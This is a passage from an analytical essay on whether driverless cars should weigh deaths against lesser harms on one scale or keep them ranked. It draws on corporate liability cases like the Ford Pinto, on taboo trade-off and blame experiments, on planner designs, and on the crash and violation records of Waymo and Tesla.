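Another objection is that these distinctions are irrelevant to a machine, because a car cannot be angry, careless or malicious. *The New Trolley Problem* notes that driverless cars' dilemmas differ significantly from human ones because the direct action comes from a machine rather than a human agent. Harris similarly compares a driverless car to a tossed coin, since both select an option without deciding anything. If fault requires a mind, then perhaps the harms a car causes differ only in outcome.

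This does not follow even for the car's own driving. Careless driving means driving below a certain standard, and an observer can check a car against that standard without knowing what, if anything, it was thinking. The British definition of a traffic infraction takes this approach. The only distinctions that stop applying are those that depend on malice, such as whether a robotaxi tailgated out of spite.

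The people who built the car can still be malicious or negligent. Two companies' cars might run identical software with the same low weight on collisions. At one company, engineers warned that the weight would make the cars pass cyclists too closely, and managers kept it because it made trips faster. The other company tested the weight carefully and relied on the best evidence available, which turned out to be wrong. If each company's car then kills a cyclist in the same way, the first company has done something much worse, even though the weights and outcomes are identical.

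English judges already treat this sort of fault as serious. According to 2 Hare Court, the starting point for gross negligence manslaughter is 12 years in prison when an employer's long-standing and serious disregard for employees' safety, motivated by cost-cutting, leads to a death. A court could reason the same way about managers who disregarded cyclists' safety to save passengers time.

Choosing a finite weight on death cannot be enough to establish fault, because any company that puts cars on the road knows that some of them will eventually be involved in a death. A court would ask whether the people responsible took enough care given the risk, for example by testing the consequences, listening to warnings and telling regulators what they knew. The Reward Reports that Gilbert and colleagues propose would make this easier to judge. But having to publish them might deter companies from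 writing their reasons down, since a frank calculation can look callous in court, as Ford discovered with the Pinto.

Blame is harder to assign when hundreds of people have each contributed a little. One team may choose the weight, another the test routes, and a third the delay before braking, and nobody may know how the three interact. There may then be no individual whose conduct was bad enough for a criminal conviction. This is a serious practical problem for the fourth view, and prosecutors could be tempted to settle for charging the person in the driver's seat, as they did in Tempe.

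Some deaths will involve no fault. A company may have done everything it reasonably could, and its car may still kill a child who runs into the road. The company is then in roughly the position of Williams's lorry driver. A company cannot feel regret, but its managers can, and the company can still stop the car, get help, tell the family and the regulator what happened, and look for a way to prevent it from happening again.

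## Whether people accept trades between these harms

Most people recoil from weighing a death against scraped bollards, and supporters of a ranking can cite that reaction as evidence that no exchange rate between the two is right. Defenders of a single scale reply that the same people make such a trade whenever they drive and just dislike thinking about it.

If people recoil from trading these harms because of a judgement about value, they should keep refusing even when refusing leaves them worse off. A mere reluctance to face the trade should weaken when someone describes the trade differently or doesn't mention what is being given up.

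### Taboo trade-offs

Fiske and Tetlock pointed out in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people find it offensive, not just difficult, to be asked what their children or friendships are worth in money. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied this reaction experimentally in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. They define a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that nobody may trade it for ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against something like money, while a tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another, as when a surgeon can save only one of two patients.

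Tetlock and colleagues call the underlying idea "constitutive incommensurability", which is stronger than the lack of a common unit. It means that comparing two things damages one of them, as when someone becomes less of a friend by working out the cash value of a friendship.

In their first experiment, they sorted students from campus political groups into libertarians, conservatives, liberals and socialists. The students judged five routine purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, such as votes, body organs and adoption rights. On a seven-point scale of outrage, the taboo purchases averaged 4.48 and the routine ones 2.68. Libertarians were hardly bothered by either. Liberals and conservatives were more willing to volunteer against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights when asked just after reading the list of taboo purchases than when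 asked before (about 5.6 out of 7, against 4.4). Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, since merely thinking about the trades seemed to make people want to reaffirm their values.

The second experiment is more relevant to a planner. Each of 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or on equipment and salaries. In other versions, the director had one liver and had to choose between two sick boys. Depending on the version, he decided quickly and easily or after long thought. The table gives the average outrage at him on a scale from 1 to 7.

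| The director's choice | Decided quickly | Decided slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny over the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| The money over Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| One boy over the other | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Johnny lives in both versions in the top row, but outrage more than doubled when the director had to think before saving him. When the director had to choose between two boys, people thought better of him if he agonised. They were judging how he decided as well as what happened to the child. By analogy, people might object to a planner that gives a death a finite weight, even if the planner brakes for every pedestrian, because its designers treated a death as open to calculation.

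However, Johnny is a named child who will certainly die without the money, whereas a car that passes a cyclist slightly too close adds a tiny risk to a stranger. Someone could consistently condemn the director and still accept the pass. The participants were also judging another person's choice, which required no sacrifice from them. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that when a community declares a value infinite, it is stating a preference that its members' actual choices may contradict.

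Tetlock's *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade once someone presents it as routine or tragic. This supports the view that they are reluctant to face trades they would otherwise make. But the new description may contain new information. If the hospital's $1 million would pay for other children's operations, a person who changes her mind may be responding to those children's needs rather than to the wording.

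### The Ford Pinto memo

The Ford Pinto is the best-known case of a car company pricing lives. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a Californian freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, suffered fatal burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was permanently disfigured, according to the appeal judgment in Open Casebook's *Punitive Damages*. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The judge later cut the punitive award to $3.5 million.

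Ford wrote its cost-benefit memo in 1973 to argue against a stricter fuel-leak rule that NHTSA was considering. Production of the Pinto had begun some three years earlier, so the memo cannot explain why Ford put the car's fuel tank where it did. The memo dealt with fires after rollovers, whereas the Pinto was notorious for fires after rear-end crashes. It covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks from every manufacturer, and it estimated costs to society rather than Ford's legal bills. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) nevertheless claimed that Ford had waited eight years to make cheap improvements because this internal analysis found them unprofitable, and many people still tell the story this way.

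In the memo, the safety measure cost $11 per vehicle, or $137.5 million in total, and its benefits were about $49.5 million. Most of the benefit, $36 million, came from preventing 180 deaths valued at $200,000 each. With the other $13.5 million unchanged, the benefits would have exceeded the cost if each life had been valued above about $690,000.

Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, argues that Ford was right to do the calculation but put far too low a price on a life. He traces Ford's figure of $200,000 to typical court awards, which replace a dead person's income and are much smaller than the value of a statistical life. Ford had taken its figures from NHTSA's 1972 estimates, so the regulator had undervalued life too.

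None of this excuses Ford, which knew from crash tests that the Pinto's fuel system was vulnerable at fairly low speeds. NHTSA counted 27 deaths in rear-end crashes with fires, far fewer than Mother Jones had claimed, but still found the design defective, and Ford recalled 1.5 million cars in 1978. The public outcry is poor evidence of how people feel about pricing deaths in general, because they may have been angry that Ford had set a price at all, that the price was so low, or that the company seemed to be keeping the savings.

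### What mock jurors punished

General Motors faced similar anger over a 1973 memo that also valued a life at $200,000. A GM engineer had calculated that preventing all fuel-fed fires was worth about $2.20 per new car, but added that a human fatality was "really beyond value, subjectively". Lawyers for six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, and one juror complained that to the company "we're just like numbers". Using $7 million per life, Viscusi puts the benefit at $77 per car, so a better calculation would have favoured moving the tank.

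In *Corporate risk analysis*, Viscusi tested whether jurors would be more lenient towards a company that had properly weighed the cost of a safety change against its benefits. The study involved almost 500 people eligible for jury service, and Viscusi later ran a smaller follow-up. Participants read about a car company that could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing an electrical system, at a cost of $40 million, or $400 per car, but had not done so. The victims' families had already received $800,000 in compensation, and participants decided whether to add punitive damages.

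| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued each life at $800,000, based on court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued each life at $3 million, the figure NHTSA used | No lower | $10 million |
| Had an analysis but ignored it (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |
| Explained how such analyses had improved safety (sequel) | 76% | $1 million |

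The change cost $4 million per life saved, so it failed a cost-benefit test even at NHTSA's value for a life. Yet the company that followed the government's method received the heaviest punishment. The cost of the change made surprisingly little difference to the punishment. In another version, without an analysis, the change cost only $1 million per life, and the median award was still $1 million.

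Viscusi suggests that the $3 million acted as an anchor, a number that jurors felt they had to exceed to make the company take safety more seriously. He also blames hindsight, because jurors compare a cheap part with a death that has already happened, whereas the company had faced only a small probability of one. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, objects that psychologists define hindsight bias differently, as overestimating how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. All the participants knew about the deaths, and Viscusi had no evidence that those who read about an analysis thought the crash more likely. MacCoun thinks that some of the results may reflect a real conflict between risk analysis and ordinary ideas of justice.

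The companies being compared also differed in how much they knew about the danger. The company with no analysis thought there might be some risk but did not expect it to be significant. A company that has multiplied expected deaths by a price knows much more, and going ahead anyway looks worse on most accounts of fault. The rise from $1 million to $3.5 million may therefore be punishment for knowingly accepting deaths. That cannot explain the further rise to $10 million, because the companies at $3.5 million and $10 million had both done an analysis, so anchoring is the more likely cause there.

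The last row of the table fits Tetlock's point about presentation. In that case, the company explained that it had rejected this change in favour of others that might save more lives for less money. This turned a trade between lives and money into one between some lives and others, and the median award fell back to $1 million. Even so, three-quarters of the participants wanted to punish the company.

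Participants read a short summary individually, without hearing witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, so the dollar amounts are a poor guide to real verdicts. The experiment is better evidence that people dislike explicit prices than that they reject the trades behind them.

Companies may respond by no longer writing down a value for the lives at risk. A General Motors memo told staff to avoid words such as "defect" and "safety" in their reports. In 2007 the company estimated that recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch would cost $100 million, and it did not recall them until 2014. Viscusi found no sign that anyone had put a value on the lives at risk. At the official value of $9.1 million per life, the 13 deaths the company acknowledged came to $118 million, enough to justify the recall. He suspects that fear of lawsuits discouraged such a calculation, though he concedes that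 nobody has established the link.

### Who pays for the trade

Research on self-driving cars has mostly asked about deaths. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of nearly 2,000 Americans. In one, 76 percent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But few wanted to own such a car. When participants rated their likelihood of buying a self-driving car from 0 to 100, the median was 59 if the government left the cars unregulated and 21 if it required them to minimise deaths.

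People therefore approved of a trade in general but rejected it when they might be the ones harmed. This is a reason not to base a car's weights on a survey of moral opinions, because the answers depend on whether people imagine themselves inside the car or outside it. The purchase ratings are not much more reliable, since participants were imagining a product they couldn't buy. People in several American cities now ride in robotaxis without knowing how the software would weigh their lives against a pedestrian's. They may be indifferent to the question, or may just never think of it.

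Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, deny any real conflict between the cars people think moral and the cars they would buy. They point out that most people would not divert a trolley from five strangers onto their own four children, and do not think it wrong to refuse. But a parent's duty to a child is a weak basis for a carmaker to favour its customers, because an owner's special concern for her family does not reduce what the company owes pedestrians.

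Some of the same researchers created the Moral Machine, the survey that Harris attacked for inviting people to choose who should die. Visitors to a website saw a car with failed brakes and picked one of two outcomes. By 2018 the survey had collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old.

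The sample was large but not representative, because the participants were volunteers who found the website. The two-way choice also hid some opinions. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) let people say that a car should treat the potential victims equally, most of them did. A preference for the young in a forced choice may therefore come from people who would rather the car ignored age.

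Furey and Hill add that the pictures left out details that affect moral judgement. Some participants took a figure with a medical symbol for a doctor and others for a patient. The survey also omitted cases such as a car that must hit either a driver wearing a seatbelt or one without. Hitting the belted driver would probably save more lives, but it would punish someone for being careful.

Members of the project also trained an algorithm on the choices of 1.3 million participants and said that it could arguably make credible decisions in such dilemmas. That goes beyond starting a public discussion, which the researchers could say was their only aim. Even a perfect record of public opinion would not justify basing such decisions on it, since a majority can approve of something unjust.

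More basically, the survey asked people to choose only between deaths, and not to weigh deaths against tailgating or damaged bollards. The outcomes were certain, and respondents were told nothing about how the car had been driving. Its forty million answers therefore cannot show whether people would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death to save a fence.

### Comparing ordinary paths

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) studies choices closer to those a planner usually makes. The researchers built 92 traffic scenarios, with several ways of driving through each one, and asked people which drive they preferred in each pair. They also scored how badly each drive violated 14 driving rules, so they could test whether the scores predicted people's choices.

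One predictor was a rulebook that experts had written without looking at the answers. Others were statistical models fitted to the answers, including logistic regression, which gives each rule a weight and adds them up. The 14 rules were enough to predict most of the choices well. The rulebook was somewhat less accurate than the fitted models, but not excessively so, and people could inspect its reasons more easily.

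A ranking can therefore describe everyday preferences fairly well, but so can a weighted sum. The two methods agree whenever the safer drive is also the smoother one, or when the difference in safety is large. The pairs on which they disagree have a tiny extra risk on one side and a great deal of damage or delay on the other. If the methods agree on 90 pairs out of 100, only the other ten can show which one a person follows, and a method could match 90% of that person's answers while getting all ten wrong.

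People watching short clips also cannot see small changes in risk. A viewer can see a car pass close to a cyclist, but cannot see the chance of a death rise from one in ten million to two in ten million. She may prefer a wide pass because it looks polite or because she believes it is safer, and her choice does not show which reason applied.

### Blame for the same mistake

Experiments on blame can hold the outcome fixed and change only the conduct. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

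Participants' blame depended on who had made the error, not only on the outcome. They evidently held the machine to a standard of conduct too, although it had no intentions to judge. The lighter blame for the machine when both had erred resembles the aftermath of the crash in Tempe, where the human operator was criminally charged and Uber was not.

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers overall, though they blamed both less for mistakes in difficult situations. In the study, either a human or a machine was driving alone, so participants were not dividing the blame for a single crash between the two.

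A newer study suggests that people respond to more than conduct. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues described accidents in which another vehicle was at fault. Participants still held the maker of a self-driving car more liable than a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car in the same position. The self-driving car drew their attention, and they then imagined ways it might have avoided the crash. A company could therefore be blamed for a crash when a human driver would not be, even if its car met every standard of careful driving.

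In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) asked 274 people with advanced training in philosophy to judge stories about everyday, low-stakes driving. The stories separately varied the driver's character, whether he obeyed the traffic rules, and the outcome. All three affected how acceptable the participants found the driving, regardless of which school of ethics they favoured. Philosophers are not typical road users, but the utilitarians among them would be the group most likely to judge by outcome alone.

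These results support the fourth view as a description of how people judge drivers, but they do not prove that the judgements are correct. People may blame careless driving partly because they expect it to cause deaths in future. The results also do not show that people refuse exchange rates, because someone can care about character, rules and outcomes and still let a good enough outcome make up for a broken rule.

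### A study that would separate the two readings

Researchers would need the same people to choose both with and without being shown how much time is gained per death, and to live with their choices, to find out whether people reject the trade or only dislike seeing it. A robotaxi company could recruit regular passengers and let each of them choose between two lawful settings for a month. Suppose the slower setting adds 30 seconds to each trip and prevents one pedestrian's death in every ten million trips. The faster setting would then save passengers about 83,000 hours for each extra death.

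Half the passengers would see only the delay and the risk per trip. The other half would also see the rate in hours gained per death. The researchers would offer the choice again with longer delays, up to perhaps ten minutes, and with other harms such as scraped bollards. After two weeks they would show everyone both descriptions, explain the trade each person's setting implied, and let them change the setting for the rest of the month.

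If many passengers chose the faster setting, switched to the slower one in embarrassment when they saw the rate, and drifted back within days, their objection would look like reluctance to face a trade they were willing to make. If passengers kept the slower setting however long the delay, including those who chose the faster one before seeing the rate, they would be acting on the value they profess. People who put up with a delay of 30 seconds but not ten minutes would have an exchange rate after all, though perhaps a much higher one than the government's.

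A second comparison would test whether people object to how a car behaves, apart from the delay and risk of death it causes. The researchers would offer passengers two settings with the same delay and the same estimated risk of death. One would follow other cars closely on otherwise empty motorways, and the other would leave a normal gap but drive slightly faster. Passengers who cared only about outcomes would have little reason to prefer either, provided they believed the estimates. If most passengers gave up time or money to avoid the tailgating, they would be objecting to something that the risk of death does not measure. The researchers should also ask the drivers in front, because they would be the ones being tailgated.

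## Whether separate categories change how a car drives

Keeping harms in separate categories matters to other road users mainly if it changes how cars drive. Defenders of a single scale can argue that it doesn't, because a weighted sum with suitable weights picks the same path as a ranking or a limit on risk. Critics reply that no fixed set of weights stays suitable for long, so cars that use a single scale will drive differently from cars that keep harms separate.

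*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) compares the methods on a simple problem, in which a car must reach a target by a short path while keeping out of an unsafe area. Suppose it has three paths (the numbers are invented):

| Path | Length | Distance inside the unsafe area |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100 m | 20 m |
| Curved | 110 m | 8 m |
| Detour | 140 m | 0 m |

A limit of 20 unsafe metres allows all three paths, so the car takes the direct one. A weighted sum that adds 2 points for every unsafe metre gives a total of 126 for the curved path and 140 for each of the other two, so the car takes the curved path. The car takes the detour if it ranks safety first, if the weight in the sum is above 3.75, or if the limit is zero, so someone who watched it take the detour could not tell which method it was using.

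The dispute is therefore about whether one set of weights can keep matching a ranking across thousands of different situations.

### Five principles in one total

One of the first planners to build ethical principles into ordinary driving came from the Technical University of Munich. The planner, described by Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, calculates the risk to every road user from each path the car could take. The risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected severity of the injury, on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimated severity from US crash records, based on the speeds and masses involved, the angle of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. They left out property damage because they think preventing injury must always come first.

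The first principle sets a maximum acceptable risk. The car may take a path above this threshold only if it has no valid alternative, and it then minimises risk, ignoring comfort and progress. When valid paths are available, it adds risk, comfort and progress together.

The other four principles are all terms in the risk score. The planner should lower the average risk, spread risk equally, limit the worst injury that could occur however unlikely it is, and give less weight to risks that people have brought on themselves:

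risk score = (w₁ × average risk) + (w₂ × inequality) + (w₃ × worst injury) − (w₁ × discount for responsibility)

Because these terms are added, a gain on one principle can make up for a loss on another. Suppose one path exposes a cyclist to a risk of 1 and a pedestrian to a risk of 7, while another exposes both to a risk of 7. With only two people, inequality is the difference between their risks. If the worst possible injury is the same on both paths and nobody is to blame, adding average risk and inequality with equal weights gives 4 + 6 = 10 for the first path and 7 + 0 = 7 for the second. The planner therefore chooses the second path, even though it puts the cyclist in more danger and helps nobody. It would choose the first only if the weight on equality were less than half the weight on average risk.

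Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard planner that ignored risk. They left out responsibility because the simulated traffic did not react to the car.

They then looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, and plotted the changes without giving percentages. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone. The ethical planner raised the car's own risk slightly compared with the selfish one, but clearly lowered the risk to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the most risk, because a collision injures them more severely.

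The simulated crashes gave weaker support. Total injury to people outside the car was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners, though there were few crashes to compare. The study is good evidence that a car drives differently when its designers count other people's risk. But it provides little evidence about the effect of keeping harms separate, because the selfish planner didn't count other people's risk at all.

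### Ranked planners in simulation

Halder and colleagues tested their planner, which turns a ranking of graded violations into a single number, in 1,750 scenarios with 12 ranked rules. They compared it with the usual step-by-step method, which minimises violation of the most important rule, keeps only the paths that achieve that minimum, and then moves on to the next rule. The step-by-step method found no usable path in 51.3 percent of the scenarios. In the rest, the two methods did almost equally well, but the step-by-step method took 4.9 seconds on average and the single-number planner took 0.38 seconds.

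This gives defenders of a single scale only limited support, because the comparison did not include the kind of weights engineers usually tune by hand.

Two planners with the same ranking can also drive differently. Penlington and colleagues compared their own method, which gradually shrinks the weights on lower rules, with the step-by-step method, using the same five ranked rules for both. The two tied in 117 of 150 recorded traffic scenarios. In two of the others, the step-by-step planner settled on a poor path, left the road and stopped.

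They also simulated 15 versions of a traffic jam in which another vehicle cuts in. The ranking favoured moving into the free lane. The step-by-step planner stayed in the queue every time, while the new planner changed lanes in 14 versions and got the better-ranked result in 13. However, the new planner had a higher average violation of the most important rule, which covers collisions and clearance, at 0.0038 against 0.00006 for the step-by-step planner. A few bad runs probably account for this difference, which the count of 13 wins doesn't show.

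Averages across rules can hide just as much. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* describes a weighted planner with much larger weights on safety than on traffic law, comfort or efficiency. In 150 scenarios, its average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was only 0.04 percentage points below that of recorded human drivers. But its compliance was 2.9 points lower than theirs on avoiding surfaces a car cannot cross, 2.3 points lower on speed limits and 2.1 points lower on staying within the drivable area. Its compliance with the other 13 rules must therefore have been about half a point higher than theirs on average.

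That planner squares each violation before multiplying it by a weight, which makes the calculation more reliable but barely penalises small violations. Suppose a car gains 1 point for every metre it crosses over a lane boundary. If the penalty is 10 points per metre, it always outweighs the gain. If the penalty is 10 times the square of the distance, the car scores highest by crossing 1 ÷ (2 × 10) = 0.05 metres, or 5 centimetres, over the boundary. A weight of 1,000 reduces this to half a millimetre, but no finite weight reduces it to zero.

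Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) address the dispute most directly in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*. They work at Torc Robotics, Daimler Truck's self-driving subsidiary, and tested research software in simulation. They prove that, for a class of well-behaved problems, a weighted sum gives the same result as a ranking exactly when its weights lie within a certain region. If the penalties are not squared, a computer can find such weights.

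Engineers commonly try to imitate a ranking by setting the weights for safety, law and comfort far apart, in a ratio such as 100 to 10 to 1. Hajieghrary and colleagues found that nearly equal weights worked in nine of the 11 types of scenario for which they could calculate weights. Each weight has to be larger than what the car could gain by breaking that rule, so a huge weight on safety doesn't make up for too small a weight on comfort. In some cases comfort needed a weight of at least about 89, but the usual method gave it 10.

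However, no single set of weights stayed valid at every moment sampled in an episode, and a set that worked at one moment had typically failed by the next. Some of these failures may have changed the path by only a few centimetres. But replacing the usual weights with calculated ones roughly doubled the planner's precision score for events involving traffic law, so the choice of weights affected which rules the car broke.

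At a given moment, a weighted sum can often give the same result as a ranking, as defenders of a single scale claim, but the critics seem right that fixed weights cannot do so throughout a drive. The theory applies only approximately to real vehicles, and the categories were safety, law and comfort, which are broader than damage, aggression and death.

### Harm as a separate limit

Designers can also score harm separately while they train a system. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained software on 1,300 recorded scenarios and tested it on 75 new ones. The reward covered speed, progress, comfort and collisions. A separate ethical cost measured risk with three of the Munich principles (average risk, equality and worst injury). The software had to maximise the reward while keeping this cost below a limit.

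They also trained versions without the separate limit, or without other parts of the design. The table gives the average risks on the new scenarios, using the strictest of their three limits.

| How the software was trained | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Ethical cost subtracted from the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Separate limit, but no memory of recent traffic | 0.213 | 0.046 |
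| Separate limit, but no extra practice on dangerous moments | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| Separate limit, with memory and extra practice | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The full system imposed less than half as much risk on other people as the version with everything in one score. The separate limit seems to have helped only in combination with memory and extra practice, since the two incomplete systems also had the limit and both did slightly worse than the single-score version. The risk to others also varied widely in the four versions with an ethical cost, with standard deviations of at least 80 percent of the average.

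Enforcing the limit also required an exchange rate between cost and reward. During training, the software multiplies the cost above the limit by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward, raising the weight while the cost is over the limit. The designers choose the limit, and the software finds a weight that should enforce it. The reward still took off 15 points for hitting a pedestrian and 15 for leaving the road.

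A version that considered only the car's own risk also became safer for other people. With the full design, its risk to them was 0.099, lower than that of the single-score version meant to protect them. Smooth, cautious driving protects everyone nearby, so it is not always possible to tell from better driving whose safety the designers had in mind.

In one test, the car and an oncoming vehicle were both about to turn left. With software trained on reward alone, the car yielded but kept approaching until the two were 0.4 seconds from a collision. They did not touch, so a crash count would leave the incident out, though the other driver might well have been frightened. The full system kept the risk low throughout.

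### Training on human feedback

Another approach is to let people judge the choices and train the software on their answers. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Ethical Decision Head* with 200 descriptions of unavoidable crashes, without any driving, even in simulation. Each description was a list of 40 numbers, and the software had to choose whether to keep going, swerve left or swerve right.

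Two people with no training in ethics compared pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethical. The software then learned from a score that gave 70 percent of the weight to their preferences and 30 percent to basic safety. It chose correctly in 42.5 percent of the test cases, where the correct choice was to hit as few pedestrians as possible. Without the human feedback, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 percent.

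Mbrice and colleagues conclude that people reward self-sacrifice over saving the most lives, and that the software learned this from them. The results don't fit that explanation very well. Swerving left was the correct answer in half of the 200 cases, but the software sometimes swerved right and never left. A dislike of swerving should have affected both directions. The researchers also report that the software overfitted to noise in the raters' answers, which may explain more of the results than any moral preference. The two accuracy figures may not be comparable, because there were 40 test cases and no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3 percent.

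The study included a "Kantian" condition, in which the right answer was always to keep going. The software learned this, but a program that ignored its input could have given the same answer. An optional version of the principle subtracted 100 points for swerving into a pedestrian, enough to outweigh any possible reward, so the moral prohibition was still a number on the common scale.

### Waymo's record by category

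Crash data from public roads are better evidence of actual harm, but they don't come from a controlled comparison between planners. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues, who included Waymo employees, compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. They also had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists, and 82 percent fewer that injured motorcyclists. The researchers found no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse.

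The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injury than human drivers would have produced. There is no sign that the cars were preventing injuries by causing more property damage. Liability claims depend partly on who was at fault, which a plain count of crashes ignores.

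These figures are least informative about deaths. Roughly 1.3 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one fatal crash in 56.7 million miles. The totals also leave out dangerous or illegal driving that doesn't end in a crash.

Waymo's record with school buses shows why that matters. US drivers must generally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around one, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 illegal passes since the start of the school year, including one while a pupil was still in the road.

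Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 vehicles that month. The district had already recorded further passes after an earlier software update, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. When the company announced the recall, its safety chief said its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers.

That comparison may be correct, but it doesn't address the complaint. The reported passes had injured nobody, so they added nothing to the crash figures, and a better total hid a failure in one category. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally in large numbers, and researchers would need to know how many stopped buses each group met to tell whether Waymo was worse. The district's police objected that most drivers who receive one ticket don't get another, while Waymo's cars kept repeating the mistake.

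Waymo has also made its cars bolder. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that riders and other drivers had noticed the change, and that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. That is sensible, since a hesitant car can provoke other drivers or get hit from behind.

The crash data cannot show whether other people felt bullied. The data cover 56.7 million miles driven through January 2025, before most of the reported change. Newer crash figures would not settle the question either, because a car could crowd other drivers more often while hitting fewer of them. Waymo could measure this by counting how often its cars leave a short gap or make someone else brake hard, and publishing the results.

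### Tesla's driving styles

By late 2025, Tesla's supervised driving software let customers choose how assertively the car drives, with styles ranging from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". Tesla described "Mad Max" as driving faster and changing lanes more often than "Hurry", the next style down. NHTSA asked the company for information about "Mad Max".

An earlier case shows that a driving style can lead a car to break the law without causing a crash. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 vehicles because their software could let them roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph when it detected no other road users nearby. Tesla said it knew of no collisions or injuries from this. A planner that counts only predicted harm would treat this as a harmless way to save time, but the law requires the car to stop even when no one is there.

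In October 2025 NHTSA opened a wider investigation, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations that included running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. Tesla publishes figures that show far more miles between crashes with its software than for the average American driver. The figures it released in November 2025 were not broken down by driving style.

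A driving style could be dangerous even if the overall crash average is better than that of human drivers. In an invented example, human drivers crash once every million miles. Cars in calm styles drive 9 million miles and crash once every 2 million, while cars in the boldest style drive 1 million miles and crash once every 500,000. Together they have 4.5 + 2 = 6.5 crashes in 10 million miles, well below the 10 expected from human drivers, yet the boldest style crashes twice as often as human drivers do. Tesla's bold style may be safe, but the published average is not enough to establish that.

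### Why driving does not reveal the weights

Neither Waymo nor Tesla publishes the weights it gives each harm, and they are hard to infer from such records. If a car scrapes a bollard to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of a death, then on a single scale a death must count for at least 10,000 scraped bollards. If the car also accepts a 1-in-10-million chance of a death to avoid scraping a bollard, a death counts for no more than 10 million. Every number in between fits both choices, and so does a ranking that puts avoiding a death first whenever the risk exceeds a threshold between those two.

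Observers also don't know what risk the car predicted. When a planner multiplies a probability by a weight, doubling the weight and halving the probability leaves the penalty unchanged. A car that passes a cyclist too closely may give injury too little weight, or it may have underestimated the chance of a collision. The company would need to raise the weight in the first case and improve its predictions in the second.

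Other parts of the system can produce the same behaviour. The planner may not have generated a wider path, or a separate safety check may have rejected it. When Waymo's cars drove past school buses, the software might have misread the buses' signals, applied the wrong rule or given the rule too little weight. Video of a car passing a bus would not show which of these happened.

A learned system may have no explicit weight to publish. Tesla's recent software relies on large neural networks trained on recorded driving. Engineers also call the billions of numbers inside such a network "weights", but none of them is a value assigned to a death. A network can trade speed against safety consistently without anyone writing down the rate. Outsiders could ask what data and scores the company used in training, though these may not determine how the finished system behaves in an unusual situation.

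Designers can make learned systems easier to inspect. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) describes a planner that measures collisions, lane keeping, speed, vehicle motion, comfort and progress separately. It divides each violation by a physical scale, squares the result, and adjusts these penalties to similar ranges before combining them. An engineer can therefore see which rule a path broke, even though the planner uses a combined score. Designers also need to publish the scales, because they affect the size of each penalty. If the scale for clearance is 0.5 metres, a car that is 1 metre too close gets a penalty of about 4 before the adjustment, but with a scale of 1 metre it gets about 1.

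### The comparison that is missing

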